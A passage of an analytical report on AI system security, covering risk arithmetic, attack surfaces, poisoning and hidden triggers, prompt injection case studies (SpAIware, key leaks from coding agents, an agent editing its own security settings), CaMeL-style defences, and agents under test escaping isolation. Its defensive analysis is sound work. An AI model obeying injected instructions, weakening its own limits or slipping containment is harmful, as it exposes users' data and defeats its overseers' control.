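The calculation has a precedent outside computing. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) considers scientific reports that put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Such a figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that it isn't, and in that case a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong. Ord and colleagues point out that when the reported probability is tiny, almost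 any other value is larger, so correcting an error is more likely to raise the estimate than to lower it. The same applies to a very safe AI system, which a hijacker has little room to make safer. The comparison makes computer security look better than it is, because software, unlike a physics paper, has attackers searching it for flaws to exploit.

Engineers have a stricter version of this argument for cases where nobody can say what happens if a safety claim is false. In *Confidence*, Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) imagine an expert who claims that a system's probability of failing when needed is below y, and who puts the chance that this claim is wrong at x. In the worst case, the system always fails if the claim is wrong, so the overall probability of failure is at most x + y − xy. To guarantee a target this way, both x and y must be smaller than the target. For a target of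 1 in 1,000, an expert who claims 1 in 10,000 needs to be 99.91% confident of that claim. For a target of 1 in 100,000, the expert would need more than 99.999% confidence, and the three think it unlikely that real experts would express such confidence or be believed if they did.

In the worst case, the owner of an AI system cannot say what it would do if hijacked. To guarantee that the risk of harm is no higher than 1 in 10,000, that owner must be more than 99.99% confident that nobody will hijack it. An owner with good evidence that a hijacker could do little harm, perhaps because the agent can only read public web pages, needs far less confidence about break-ins.

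### A thousand systems with one flaw

Now suppose 1,000 organisations each run one system, again with c = 2% and h = 20%.

If the compromises are independent, about 20 systems are compromised in a typical year, and the chance of more than 40 is below 1 in 10,000. About four of the compromises cause serious harm, and more than 12 do so in fewer than one year in a thousand. This is bad, but people can plan for it. Incident teams can move from one victim to the next, and insurers can set a premium.

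Now suppose that all 1,000 share one flaw and that an attacker who finds it uses it everywhere. In one year out of 50, the attacker compromises all 1,000 systems and about 200 cause serious harm. In the other 49 years, nothing happens. If the attacker wants the same thing from every system, the outcomes may not be independent either, and at the extreme all 1,000 cause harm together in one year out of 250. The average is four harms a year in every case, so it doesn't show that incident teams could face 200 or even 1,000 harms at once.

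The 90% detection rate also means less when the systems run the same monitoring. An attack that gets past the monitor at one organisation will probably get past it at the others, so the monitoring may catch a given attack at nearly every organisation or at almost none.

Shared software has advantages that the calculation omits. Together, users can pay for better security than each could afford alone, which lowers c, and one patch can repair every copy. Whether sharing is worthwhile depends partly on how quickly owners install the patch, and their response to React2Shell was not encouraging. AI models are an extreme case of shared software, because thousands of businesses may use the same weights, and an input that misleads one copy will often mislead the rest. The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026 would be an even wider shared flaw, because otherwise unrelated organisations rely on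 the same mathematics.

### Banks, insurance and recovery

Banks continue to process payments even though their software has vulnerabilities and criminals break into some of them. The web also keeps working despite similar break-ins. For many AI systems, this is a good objection to the fifth premise, or at least to the suggestion that a takeover must be disastrous.

Banks manage because they keep the losses from most takeovers bearable. They limit transfers, hold suspicious ones, keep separate records to compare, and can often reverse a payment or refund the customer. Suppose a bank faces a 2% yearly chance of a break-in that would cost it a million dollars. The expected loss is $20,000 a year, so spending $500,000 a year to prevent it would not make sense. Similarly, the owner of an AI agent that issues refunds of up to $50, with a daily limit on the total, can tolerate a fairly high c because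 the harm is capped and can be compensated with money.

The comparison with banking fails when nobody can undo the harm. A hospital cannot reverse an overdose, and a developer cannot recall model weights that a thief has copied. Banks also know from long experience how much fraud costs them, while the owner of a new kind of agent has no such experience. So the banking example mostly shows that the target should depend on the harm. It gives no reason to expect a system to meet a target of 1 in 10,000 for deaths.

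A related objection accepts that attackers will get in and relies on detection, recovery and insurance to break the link between compromise and harm. Catching 90% of compromises in time cuts the floor on risk by a factor of ten, which may be cheaper than preventing them. But an agent that can send a thousand messages in a minute leaves little time to catch a compromise. The monitor also has to keep working after the system it watches has been compromised, and Bloomfield and colleagues warn that attacks are likely to undermine the independence of safety barriers. For example, an intruder with an administrator's password may be able to switch off the monitor too.

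Recovery often begins by stopping the system, which is fine for a chatbot but harder for rail networks and power plants. Many of their systems stop when something seems wrong, and Bloomfield and colleagues point out that this makes it relatively easy to put them out of service. An attacker who wants to stop the trains only has to make something seem wrong. Insurance compensates victims but doesn't prevent the harm, and it works best when claims are independent. An insurer with reserves for 12 claims a year can cover 1,000 independent systems, but it would go bankrupt if 1,000 identical systems all failed together.

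### Checking the result instead of the software

One objection to the first premise comes from elections. People may not need a claim about how the system will behave, as long as they can check what it produced.

Rivest and Wack (2006), in *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems*, worried about touch-screen voting machines that kept only an electronic record. If the software recorded a vote wrongly, there was no other record to check it against. They cite a machine that should have held 10,000 votes but could hold only 3,000. It lost 4,400 votes, and officials had to run part of the election again. Testing machines on election day would probably have missed the fault, because a test would have needed more than 3,000 votes to trigger it. Even when a test finds a fault, it does not show whether the fault affected the result.

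They proposed that elections stop depending on the software. A voting system is software-independent if an unnoticed error or change in its software cannot cause an undetectable change in the result. For example, if voters mark paper ballots or check printed ones, and a machine counts the votes, the paper can reveal a miscount. The system is strongly software-independent if officials can also correct the result without another election, which they can do if the law accepts the paper as the official record. Auditors can check the result without recounting every ballot. In *Bayesian Tabulation Audits* (Rivest, 2018), they read a random sample of paper ballots by hand, calculate the probability that the reported winner would also win a full hand count, and enlarge the sample if that probability is too low.

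Without such a check, Rivest writes, confidence in the outcome is no better than confidence that the software is correct, has not been tampered with and has been properly installed. The argument about AI has the same conclusion, but elections avoid the problem because they have paper records.

Software independence escapes this argument, but people then have to rely on something other than the software. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) points out that software independence leaves open which procedures or evidence to trust instead, and that a paper record is not convincing if some of it may be missing. Rivest adds that the list of where the ballots are stored should not come from the machines that counted them. According to *SOBA* (2011), software independence does not guarantee that searching the records for errors will be affordable. It also covers only whether the result is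 correct, so a machine could report the right winner and still reveal how everyone voted.

Some work by AI systems allows the same kind of check. If an AI writes a mathematical proof that a small, separate program can check, a hijacked AI can waste people's time but cannot get a false proof accepted. If it draws up a rota for a hospital ward, the head nurse can see whether each shift has enough staff. In both cases, people can check the result before acting on it, much as officials can audit an election before the winner takes office. An agent that sends payments or adjusts a pump within seconds leaves no time for this check unless its owner builds in a delay.

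Other results are too hard to check. A patient who receives subtly bad medical advice has nothing like a paper ballot to check it against. Rivest and Wack noticed a similar problem for blind voters, who may need software to read a printed ballot to them, so a voting system can be software-independent for most voters but not for them. Someone who asks a second AI to check an answer they cannot follow is also relying on software. The second AI may well catch errors, but it could be hacked too.

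So this objection succeeds for any task whose results people can check independently, without too much effort or expense, and before it is too late. Owners can also rearrange work so that more of it can be checked this way, which may sometimes be easier than securing the AI.

### Models that refuse and attackers who never come

A well-trained model might also refuse to help a hijacker. If so, h would be low even when c is high, and the fifth premise would be weaker than it looks.

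Training of this kind is useful against an attacker who can only send the model text, but less useful against one who can keep trying. If each attempt is independent, a model that refuses a harmful request 95% of the time has about a 0.6% chance of refusing 100 attempts in a row (0.95¹⁰⁰). The attacker also doesn't have to ask for anything harmful, since a false record like the one about the tape backup may be enough.

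Safety training is a weak defence against someone who controls a model's weights, because its effects are stored in those weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could strip out such safeguards and distribute an unrestricted version. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects experiments on models whose weights are public. In one, researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 worth of computing. In another, about 100 examples were enough to undo a model's safety training. Those models are old, and newer ones may resist better, but an intruder who can write to the server could more simply replace the model with one that complies with more requests, and the original model's safety training would then offer no protection.

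A more practical objection to the fourth premise is that most systems never attract a capable attacker, and many probably don't. Bloomfield and colleagues counted the 2015 attack on the Ukrainian grid as only the third public case of a targeted intrusion causing outages or physical damage. They also describe a speaker at a 2013 security conference who claimed to be able to hijack aircraft with a phone, but the demonstration used a flight simulator, and they argue that it would not have worked on certified flight systems. People exaggerate these dangers. The owner of an uninteresting system with few permissions can reasonably assume a low c for skilled attackers, though not for criminals who will break into any server they can find.

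But the systems that most need strong assurance are also the ones most worth attacking, so c and h tend to rise together, and multiplying their averages understates the risk. Suppose 90 low-value systems have c = 0.1% and h = 1%, and 10 high-value ones have c = 10% and h = 50%. The average c is about 1.1% and the average h is 5.9%, which multiply to about 0.06%. The true average risk is 0.5%, almost eight times as much, and nearly all of it comes from the 10 high-value systems. A system can also move from the low-value group to the high-value one without any change in its software, because its owner connects it to something important.

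### Necessary at most

A safety claim depends on security only if an attacker who took over the system could cause the harm in question and nobody would catch the result in time. A lobby screen that shows the weather doesn't meet the first condition, and an election with well-kept paper ballots mostly doesn't meet the second. A powerful AI agent that takes irreversible actions meets both.

The agent that cancelled its user's doctor's appointment showed that security is never sufficient for safety. If c is zero, the risk formula reduces to u, the risk from the system as its builders made it, and u can have any value. Security measures can even raise u, as when a locked pump locks out a nurse. Suppose an AI system has a 1% yearly chance of causing serious harm without being hacked, and c and h are 2% and 20% as before. Its total risk is about 1.4% a year. Making it impossible to hack would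 lower that to 1%, which is still 100 times the target.

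## The ways into an AI system

To lower c, the yearly chance that someone takes over an AI system, its owner has to know where an attacker could get in. Security engineers were trying to measure these openings, called the attack surface, long before AI agents existed. Their measure fits agents fairly well, with one gap.

### Measuring an attack surface

Microsoft began a large security effort in January 2002, but it was hard to tell whether it was working. In *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, Howard, Pincus and Wing argued against judging security by the number of bugs found, because that number leaves out undiscovered bugs and gives easily exploited bugs the same weight as those that are hard to exploit. They instead measured a system's attack surface by counting 20 kinds of opportunity for attack, such as open network connections and enabled guest accounts. By this count, Windows Server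 2003 with its default settings was much less exposed than earlier versions. Switching on Microsoft's web server added a lot to the attack surface of Windows NT 4.0 but little to that of Server 2003.

Manadhata, Kaynar and Wing's *A Formal Model of the Attack Surface of a Software System* weights each part of the attack surface by the damage an attacker could do with it, divided by the effort needed. In their scheme, the surface grows with the number of programs and files an attacker could control or use, the number of channels leading to them, and how broad the access rights are. The result can rank two versions of a system that face the same attackers, but it does not give the probability of a break-in, so it cannot be used to set a value for c.

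This ratio suits agents. An attacker can put text in front of an agent that browses the web just by publishing a page, so the effort is close to zero, and the damage depends on what else the agent can do. But the ratio is calculated for each part separately, so it would not reflect the danger of pairing a tool that reads private files with one that posts to the web.

Howard and colleagues also defined vulnerabilities formally. Let Beh(Intend) be all the sequences of steps that the designers meant to allow, and Beh(Actual) all the sequences that the real system can carry out. The vulnerabilities are behind the difference between the two:

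Vul = Beh(Actual) − Beh(Intend)

A program might be meant to process any input of up to 512 characters and reject anything longer. If the programmer forgets to check the length, a longer input may end up running as code, which the programmer never intended. For an AI model, nobody can write out all the intended behavior. For example, an assistant should follow the instructions in some documents and ignore those in others, but nobody can list which documents belong in each group.

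### From the chips to the staff

An attacker can start with the hardware. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape when Developing and Deploying AI Systems* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), a survey from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, describes research in which someone with physical access to a machine copied a whole model by reading the unencrypted traffic to its graphics chips. A tampered chip could also corrupt the model's calculations. The owner's claim to be running the tested model would then be false, but a fingerprint of the weight files would not reveal this, because the files would be unchanged. Few attackers can get physical access to the chips, but an owner who rents machines in the cloud relies on the provider's locks and staff to prevent it.

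Borrowed software is much easier for attackers to reach. Developers download ready-made models from public sites, and one popular file format allows a model file to contain code that runs when someone opens it. Smith and Ingram report that in early 2024 researchers found more than 100 malicious models on the Hugging Face site, and that new ones were still appearing a year later despite countermeasures. One widely used library added a safe mode, but it still loaded files made for older versions in the unsafe way. In late 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name as a component of PyTorch, a standard toolkit for building models. The installer used the public copy by default, and the package collected usernames and files from the machines it reached. Like a React2Shell exploit, these attacks let attackers run their own code. They may then be able to change the weights or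 the instructions, so the owner can no longer claim that the delivered system is equivalent to the tested one.

That claim can be false even if nobody breaks in after testing. Companies often compress a model before deploying it by storing its numbers less precisely. According to Smith and Ingram, researchers have built models with a hidden fault that only this compression activates. A customer who tests the full model but deploys the compressed one would miss such a fault. Customers can easily avoid this by testing the version that will run.

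Poisoning means planting material in a model's training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants, often a response to a hidden trigger. In one experiment that the Sandia survey describes, a model recognised stop signs correctly unless the sign had a small yellow square on it, which made the model label it a speed limit sign. Language models are trained on text from the web, where anyone can contribute. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple trigger in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The largest model was trained on about 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but poisoning it took no more documents. The trigger only made the models write gibberish, so the experiment does not show that 250 documents could teach a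 model something subtler.

If a model has a hidden trigger, tests on ordinary requests don't show how it will behave when the trigger appears. Testers can't find the trigger by trying every possibility. If it is a four-word phrase from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10¹⁶ candidates, and trying a million a second would take more than 300 years. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a multi-year programme by the US intelligence community's research agency, describes two better approaches. One looks for statistical oddities in the weights, which is fast but works much less well on large models. The other works backwards from the model to the trigger. It needs far more computing and was arguably the more successful in the programme's competitions. Neither is good enough for today's large language models, because a trigger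 can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation as well as a phrase. The report calls this a "security crisis". Removing a trigger without damaging the model is also an unsolved problem. The programme also found that models pick up trigger-like faults on their own, for instance by learning to associate cows with grass, and attackers may be able to exploit these faults without poisoning anything.

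An intruder who can edit the weights directly does not need to poison the data. Smith and Ingram cite work in which small edits made a face recognition model fail only on particular people, so its overall accuracy would hardly change. An intruder who copies the weights can run the model in private and search for inputs that make it misbehave, without the owner seeing or blocking the attempts. Safety claims that rely on the owner's ability to monitor use, refuse customers or withdraw the model do not cover the stolen copy.

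An AI system's instructions and stored memory are ordinary text, and changing them takes no knowledge of machine learning. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes SpAIware, an attack on the ChatGPT app for Mac. Hidden text in a document or web page caused the app to save the attacker's instructions among its memories of the user. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server. After such an attack, it is no longer true that each session starts from the state the testers examined.

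Tools determine what a hijacked agent can do. The programming agent Claude Code asked for a person's approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but it ran one simple network-testing command without asking. According to the same paper, text hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and send them out inside that command's request. The claim that a human approves anything risky was false for this one command, which was enough to expose the keys.

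Staff can let an attacker in by accident. The systems paper lists a user who approves a request without understanding it, an administrator who sets permissions too loosely, and a developer who leaves a bug in the program that checks permissions. A bribed or disgruntled employee may do more harm. The attacker gains whatever access that person has, and any safety claim that relies on a staff member's check is only as reliable as that person.

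### Why prompt injection is hard to rule out

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as a single stream of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers put markers around each part, such as the user's request or an email to summarise, and train the model to give more weight to some parts than to others. But the model distinguishes between the parts only because of its training, and no separate mechanism stops it from treating a sentence in the email as an instruction.

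Databases once had a similar problem, and engineers found a fix. Programs give commands to most databases in a language called SQL. Suppose a website looks up a customer by pasting whatever the visitor types into a command that means "find the record with this name". A visitor can type a name, then punctuation that ends the command, then a command of their own. The database receives one string of text and runs both commands, which is called SQL injection. The fix is called a prepared statement. The program first sends the command with a blank where the name should go, and the database works out the command's structure before it receives the name. It then treats anything in the blank as a name, so if a visitor types a command, the database searches for a customer with that name instead of running the command.

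A language model has no point at which its task is fixed and everything else is treated only as data. A database can look up a name without understanding it, but an assistant has to understand an email to summarise it, and the email's meaning has to affect what the assistant writes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that researchers still lack an agreed definition of the separation between instructions and data, and do not know whether they could build a useful model that provably respects it.

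Users also often want an agent to follow instructions it finds while working. A programming agent using an unfamiliar service has to read the service's manual and follow it. A rule against following any instructions in documents would stop the attack, but it would also prevent most of the agent's work. Even perfect separation of instructions from data would not protect against false information. If someone changes the account number on an invoice, the agent pays the wrong person without following any hidden instruction. Prepared statements have the same limit, since a customer can still type in a false name.

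### An email assistant with growing permissions

An assistant that can only read its user's inbox and display summaries can still be attacked, because anyone who knows the user's address can send it text. Hidden instructions in an email might make it leave out a fraud warning from the bank or falsely report that a meeting has moved. The user is harmed only if they believe the summary, and they can check it by opening the original email. But the assistant may not be strictly read-only. If the program that displays the summary also loads images from the web, an attacker can get the assistant to put private text in an image's address, and loading the image sends that text to the attacker's server. The SpAIware attack sent out conversations this way.

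If the user then lets the assistant send email, a hidden instruction can make it forward private messages to a stranger or write to colleagues in the user's name. Some of those colleagues have their own assistants, which will read what it sends. Before, the owner could claim that the contents of the mailbox stayed there, apart from leaks like the picture. Now, whether they stay there depends on the model's judgement every time it reads a message.

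If an assistant can browse the web, people who don't know the user's email address can reach it by publishing a page or commenting on one. The assistant can also act on any site where the user is logged in. Many services reset passwords by email, so an assistant that can read mail and open links may be able to take over the user's other accounts. If the assistant can make payments, an attacker can use it to take money, and some payments cannot be reversed.

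The number of routes grows faster than the number of permissions, because each way in can lead to each kind of harm. The system starts with one way in (email) and one kind of harm (misleading the user), which makes one route. Sending adds a second kind of harm, which makes two routes. Browsing adds both a way in and a kind of harm, which makes 2 × 3 = 6, and payment adds another kind of harm, which makes 2 × 4 = 8. On this rough count, browsing adds the most routes, although most users would probably worry more about payment.

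The rule of least privilege offers cheaper protection than retraining the model. The assistant could write drafts for the user to send, or send mail only to people already in the conversation. It could use a browser with no saved logins. It could pay only people the user has paid before, up to $100 a day. These limits lower h, the chance that a takeover leads to serious harm, but they don't make the model harder to fool. They also make the assistant less convenient, since a user who wants to pay a new plumber has to do it personally.

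### Putting the rules outside the model

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* applies this approach to agents in general. Its reference monitor treats the model as untrusted, much as an operating system treats a newly downloaded program. The paper argues that security should not rest on the model's good behaviour alone, because attackers repeatedly broke such defences in image recognition and have since done the same with language models. It doesn't claim that models are malicious or that training them is useless.

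Besides least privilege, the paper draws four principles from older security work. Tamper resistance and complete mediation (checking every access) are requirements that Anderson's panel set in 1972. The other two are that information must not flow from private places to public ones unless the policy permits it, and that the design must allow for human mistakes. The paper then analyses eleven attacks on real products and counts them all as failures of information flow, so the table below lists only the other principles each attack broke.

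| Product or attack | What the attacker's text led to | Other principles broken |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Private emails left inside a link that the user clicked | Least privilege, complete mediation |
| Devin, first case | The agent's files became available at a public web address | Least privilege |
| ChatGPT memory (SpAIware) | Later conversations went to the attacker | Tamper resistance |
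| Amp | The agent changed its own security settings, then ran the attacker's code | Tamper resistance |
| DeepSeek | The attacker took over the user's account | Complete mediation |
| Command-line tools (Terminal DiLLMa) | Control codes in the model's output took effect on the user's machine | Complete mediation |
| ChatGPT Operator | Personal details moved from a logged-in site to the attacker's page | Human weak link |
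| Devin, second case | Secret keys went to the attacker | Least privilege |
| Cursor | Keys leaked after the agent read a planted work ticket | Least privilege |
| Claude Code | Keys leaked through a command that needed no approval | Least privilege |
| AI ClickFix | The agent pasted a command from a web page and ran it | Least privilege, human weak link |

The cases are good evidence that widely used products had these holes. They are weaker evidence of how often criminals exploit these holes, because ten of the eleven come from the blog of one security researcher, Johann Rehberger, who also co-wrote the paper. Sorting the cases by the principles they violate also takes judgement. For SpAIware, Operator and Cursor, the principles listed differ slightly between the paper's detailed discussion and its summary, and a principle that every case violates does little to distinguish them. Still,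 many of the proposed repairs are specific and seem practical. For example, Amp's agent should not have been able to edit the settings that limited it.

Controlling the flow of information is harder. The usual method is to label data, for example as "private" or "from a stranger", and to make everything computed from the data inherit its labels. A model mixes all its input, so the cautious approach is to give its output every label on anything it has read. After the model has read a few documents, all its output carries both labels, and the monitor has to block nearly everything or stop using the labels.

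Some critics object that a capable enough model will break out of any confinement. The paper discusses the incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which agents under test got past their isolation. Engineers had blocked the agents' direct internet access, but the agents could still use a shared software download service, which could make outside requests on their behalf. The paper concludes that the engineers had not applied complete mediation, which requires checking every access, and that the incident does not show containment to be impossible. That seems right about this case, but containment then works only if engineers find every indirect route before the agents do, and a large shared service may have many.

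### CaMeL and what it costs

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, is probably the closest thing that agents have to a prepared statement. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain the design. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Priya a summary of some meeting notes:

1. A planning model sees the request but not the notes. It writes a short program that fetches the notes, has them summarised and sends the result to Priya.
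2. A quarantined model reads the notes and writes the summary. It has no tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program, keeps track of where each piece of data came from, and can check each tool call against security rules.

Hidden text in the notes can spoil the summary, but it cannot add another recipient, because the program was complete before any model read the notes.

Researchers usually test such defences on *AgentDojo*, a simulated environment with 97 tasks, such as managing email and using an online bank, and 629 security test cases. These tests overstate how well many defences work, because the hostile text never changes. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences with attacks that adapt to each one. One filter had blocked every standard attack on a small model, GPT-4o-mini, but the adapted attacks succeeded 28% of the time. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall,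 but it also reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models tested. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than lightweight defences, partly because its planning model has to write long programs.

Most of the lost usefulness comes from having to plan before seeing the data. If the notes turn out to be in two files and the program expects one, an ordinary agent opens the other file, but a CaMeL agent can only do what its program provides for. The problem is worse for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted the design to these agents. To cover whatever might appear on the screen, the agents' plans contained about 40 branches on average, compared with about four for AgentDojo tasks. The adapted agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker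 could still choose which branch an agent followed, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. If the plan says to close any cookie notice, for instance, a fake notice can get the agent to click on the attacker's advertisement.

CaMeL agents can also lose their protection when they work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three of them and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie. One agent read the database, a coordinator had the result summarised, and a third sent the message. Text hidden in the database contained an instruction to send the data to an outside address as well. This did not change the plans of the first two agents, but the coordinator included the summary in its request to the third. The third agent treats such requests as coming from its user, so it sent the data to both Julie and the outside address. The failure illustrates a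 1999 warning from Schneider's committee that a system built from trustworthy parts is not necessarily trustworthy.

The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, makes agents pass instructions and data to each other separately. In tests on five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent had its own. With multi-CaMeL, none of the 949 attempts per model succeeded. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, giving each agent its own CaMeL lowered the task success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered the rate for those two by less than one additional point. If this trend continues, the design will reduce task success less as models get better at planning ahead.

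### Models that resist and requests that no rule anticipates

The same experiment also gives a good reason for relying on the model itself. Without CaMeL, none of the 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5, and only 1.5% succeeded against Fable 5. Two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, account for nearly all of the 12.9% average. If newer models resist attacks this well, an owner may reasonably doubt that CaMeL is worth losing 13 points of usefulness.

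*INFUSE* (2026), another prompt injection benchmark, supports the same conclusion. It tested a CaMeL-style control built for agents that run system commands, along with an adaptation of another outside control, and neither brought a measurable improvement. A model trained to resist injected instructions did better. The CaMeL-style control checked only the commands and left out the separate planning and quarantined models, so this result counts against a partial version more than against CaMeL itself. It does show that an owner cannot add one piece of the design and expect the whole benefit.

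Zero successes in 949 attempts is still compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.4%. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would have about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰⁰). Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating GPT-5.5's result as proof of immunity, since people who adapted their attacks in a large public competition got past every leading model they tried. The same arithmetic applies to multi-CaMeL's zero, but there is also an argument that this kind of attack should fail against multi-CaMeL however the attacker words it. The argument assumes that the interpreter tracks every dependency between pieces of data, and its inventors admit that the current one can miss some.

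A more serious difficulty is turning each vague request into exact permissions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* says that a perfect translation would require the request and the formal policy to agree on whether to allow each action in every situation the agent could reach. Nobody can check this directly, because ordinary language is ambiguous. For example, a rule against sharing "sensitive" data leaves unclear whether a colleague's holiday dates are sensitive. If another language model translates the request, the permissions again depend on a model.

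Ma and colleagues measured how much a request's vagueness affects an attack's chance of success. They sorted requests into those that state the action and all its details, those that leave details to a document ("pay the bill in this file"), and those that leave the action itself open ("do everything on my to-do list"). Against an undefended GPT-4o-mini, the standard attack succeeded on 87.5% of the open requests, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the two more precise kinds. Three defences that restrict the agent's actions kept the rate at or below 11% for every kind of request. But two of the three were secure partly because, on many of the open requests, they allowed the agent only to read, which prevented it from doing what the user had asked.

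In practice, agents usually ask a person for approval. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes the usual comparisons unfair to designs that enforce security rules from outside the model. Such designs, including CaMeL, complete up to 30% fewer tasks on the AgentDojo benchmark, but researchers score them as if no human were available to approve a blocked action. The unprotected agents they are compared with face no such limit, although in real use those agents frequently ask for approval. When Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals, even simple rules about information flow reduced them by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of tasks completed.

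One AI agent can ask the user to vouch for a document instead of approving each action. If a ten-item to-do list arrives by email, the user answers one question instead of ten, and probably answers it more carefully. But a user who vouches for the email also vouches for any instruction hidden in it, which the agent will then trust.

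## The security record of ordinary software

The programs that limit what an agent may do are ordinary software. They depend on operating systems, web servers and code libraries, most of which are older than any AI agent. An attacker who breaks into one of these can often get around the limits without sending the model any input. Unlike AI agents, ordinary software has decades of security records.

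### Flaws, attacks and patches

CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, gained about 40,000 entries in 2024 and about 48,000 in 2025. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports 93,450 for 2026 by 9 November, a pace of about 109,000 a year. The count rose because more people and AI models are looking for flaws and more organisations can now add entries, not because software became twice as bad in a year. The developers of the Linux kernel, for instance, have since 2024 assigned a CVE number to almost any bug fix that might matter for security.

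Attackers use few of these vulnerabilities. In 2025 VulnCheck found the first evidence of attacks on 884 of them, equal to about 2% of that year's new entries, though some of the 884 were older. The count is a minimum because it includes only attacks that somebody noticed and reported. The low share also offers software owners little reassurance, because they cannot tell in advance which vulnerabilities attackers will use.

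Attackers have become faster at exploiting newly disclosed vulnerabilities. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, estimated that the average time from a patch's release to the first attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. In 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the gap between disclosure and attack had shrunk to days and that AI would almost certainly shorten it further, DIGIT reported. By VulnCheck's count, about 29% of the vulnerabilities first exploited in 2025 were attacked on or before the day their catalogue entry appeared.

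Software owners are slow to install patches, even when the need is most urgent. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that owners took about 55 days after a patch came out to fix half of the vulnerabilities that the US government lists as under attack, and about 8% were still open after a year. If owners fixed the same share of the remaining flaws each day, about 94% would still be open five days after the patch. The true figure is probably higher, because Verizon found little patching in the first month. The 2025 report found a median of 32 days to patch flaws in devices at the edge of a network, such as firewalls, but owners fully fixed only about 54% of those flaws.

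Laziness is only part of the reason systems go unpatched. The Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI* lists systems that security staff have forgotten, manufacturers that have gone out of business, and medical devices that are hard to update because of regulation. If the manufacturer has closed, the owner may have no patch to install, and the owner of a medical device may not be allowed to install one.

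### Heartbleed and XZ Utils

OpenSSL is a free library that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. In 2012 its developers released a version with a "heartbeat", which lets a browser check that a connection is still open. The browser sends a short message and states its length, and the server sends the message back. The code never compared the stated length with the real one. An attacker could send a single byte, claim it was 64 kilobytes long, and receive whatever was next to it in the server's memory. This could include passwords or the private key the site uses to prove its identity.

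Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL's encryption software, was an honest mistake that sat in public source code for two years before anyone reported it. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric et al., 2014) estimated that between 24% and 55% of popular encrypted websites were vulnerable when OpenSSL announced the flaw. Most owners patched their sites relatively quickly, but only about 10% of the vulnerable sites replaced their certificates in the following month, and 14% of those kept the old private key. An attacker who had copied such a key could keep impersonating a site after its owner had patched it.

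XZ Utils, a set of file-compression tools, comes with most Linux systems. A volunteer, Lasse Collin, had looked after it for years. From 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent in useful improvements. Meanwhile, other accounts, which may well have belonged to the same people, complained that Collin was too slow and should share the work. Jia Tan became a maintainer (someone who can change and release the software) and in February 2024 released a version with a backdoor. On some Linux systems, the program that handles remote logins loads code from XZ. On those systems, the backdoor let anyone with a particular secret key run commands.

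Most of the backdoor was hidden in files that looked like test data. The script that activated it was in the package people downloaded but not in the public source repository, so a volunteer reading the repository would have missed it, much as a reader of Thompson's clean compiler source would have missed his backdoor. Testing would not have revealed it either, because it did nothing unless a request carried the attacker's signature.

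Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the XZ Utils backdoor because remote logins on a test machine were taking half a second longer than they should. He published the discovery on 29 March 2024, when the backdoor had reached test versions and fast-moving releases of Linux but not the stable versions that most servers run. Open source deserves only part of the credit. Freund could investigate because the code was public, but a more careful attacker would have written a faster backdoor, which he might not have noticed. Nobody knows how many such backdoors remain undetected.

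### Removing a whole class of flaw

Heartbleed was a memory-safety flaw, a mistake that lets a program read or write memory it shouldn't. C and C++ leave it to programmers to prevent such mistakes. Memory-safe languages such as Rust and Java have built-in checks, so a program with the same mistake either won't compile or stops with an error. A server written in such a language would have rejected the oversized heartbeat.

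The best evidence that software can become more secure comes from Google's Android, the operating system on most of the world's phones. Google began writing more of its new code in memory-safe languages around 2019. Memory-safety flaws made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019, 35% in 2022, 24% in 2024 and, for the first time, less than 20% in 2025. The number of these flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022 and fewer than 50 in 2024, so the share did not fall just because other kinds of flaw became more common.

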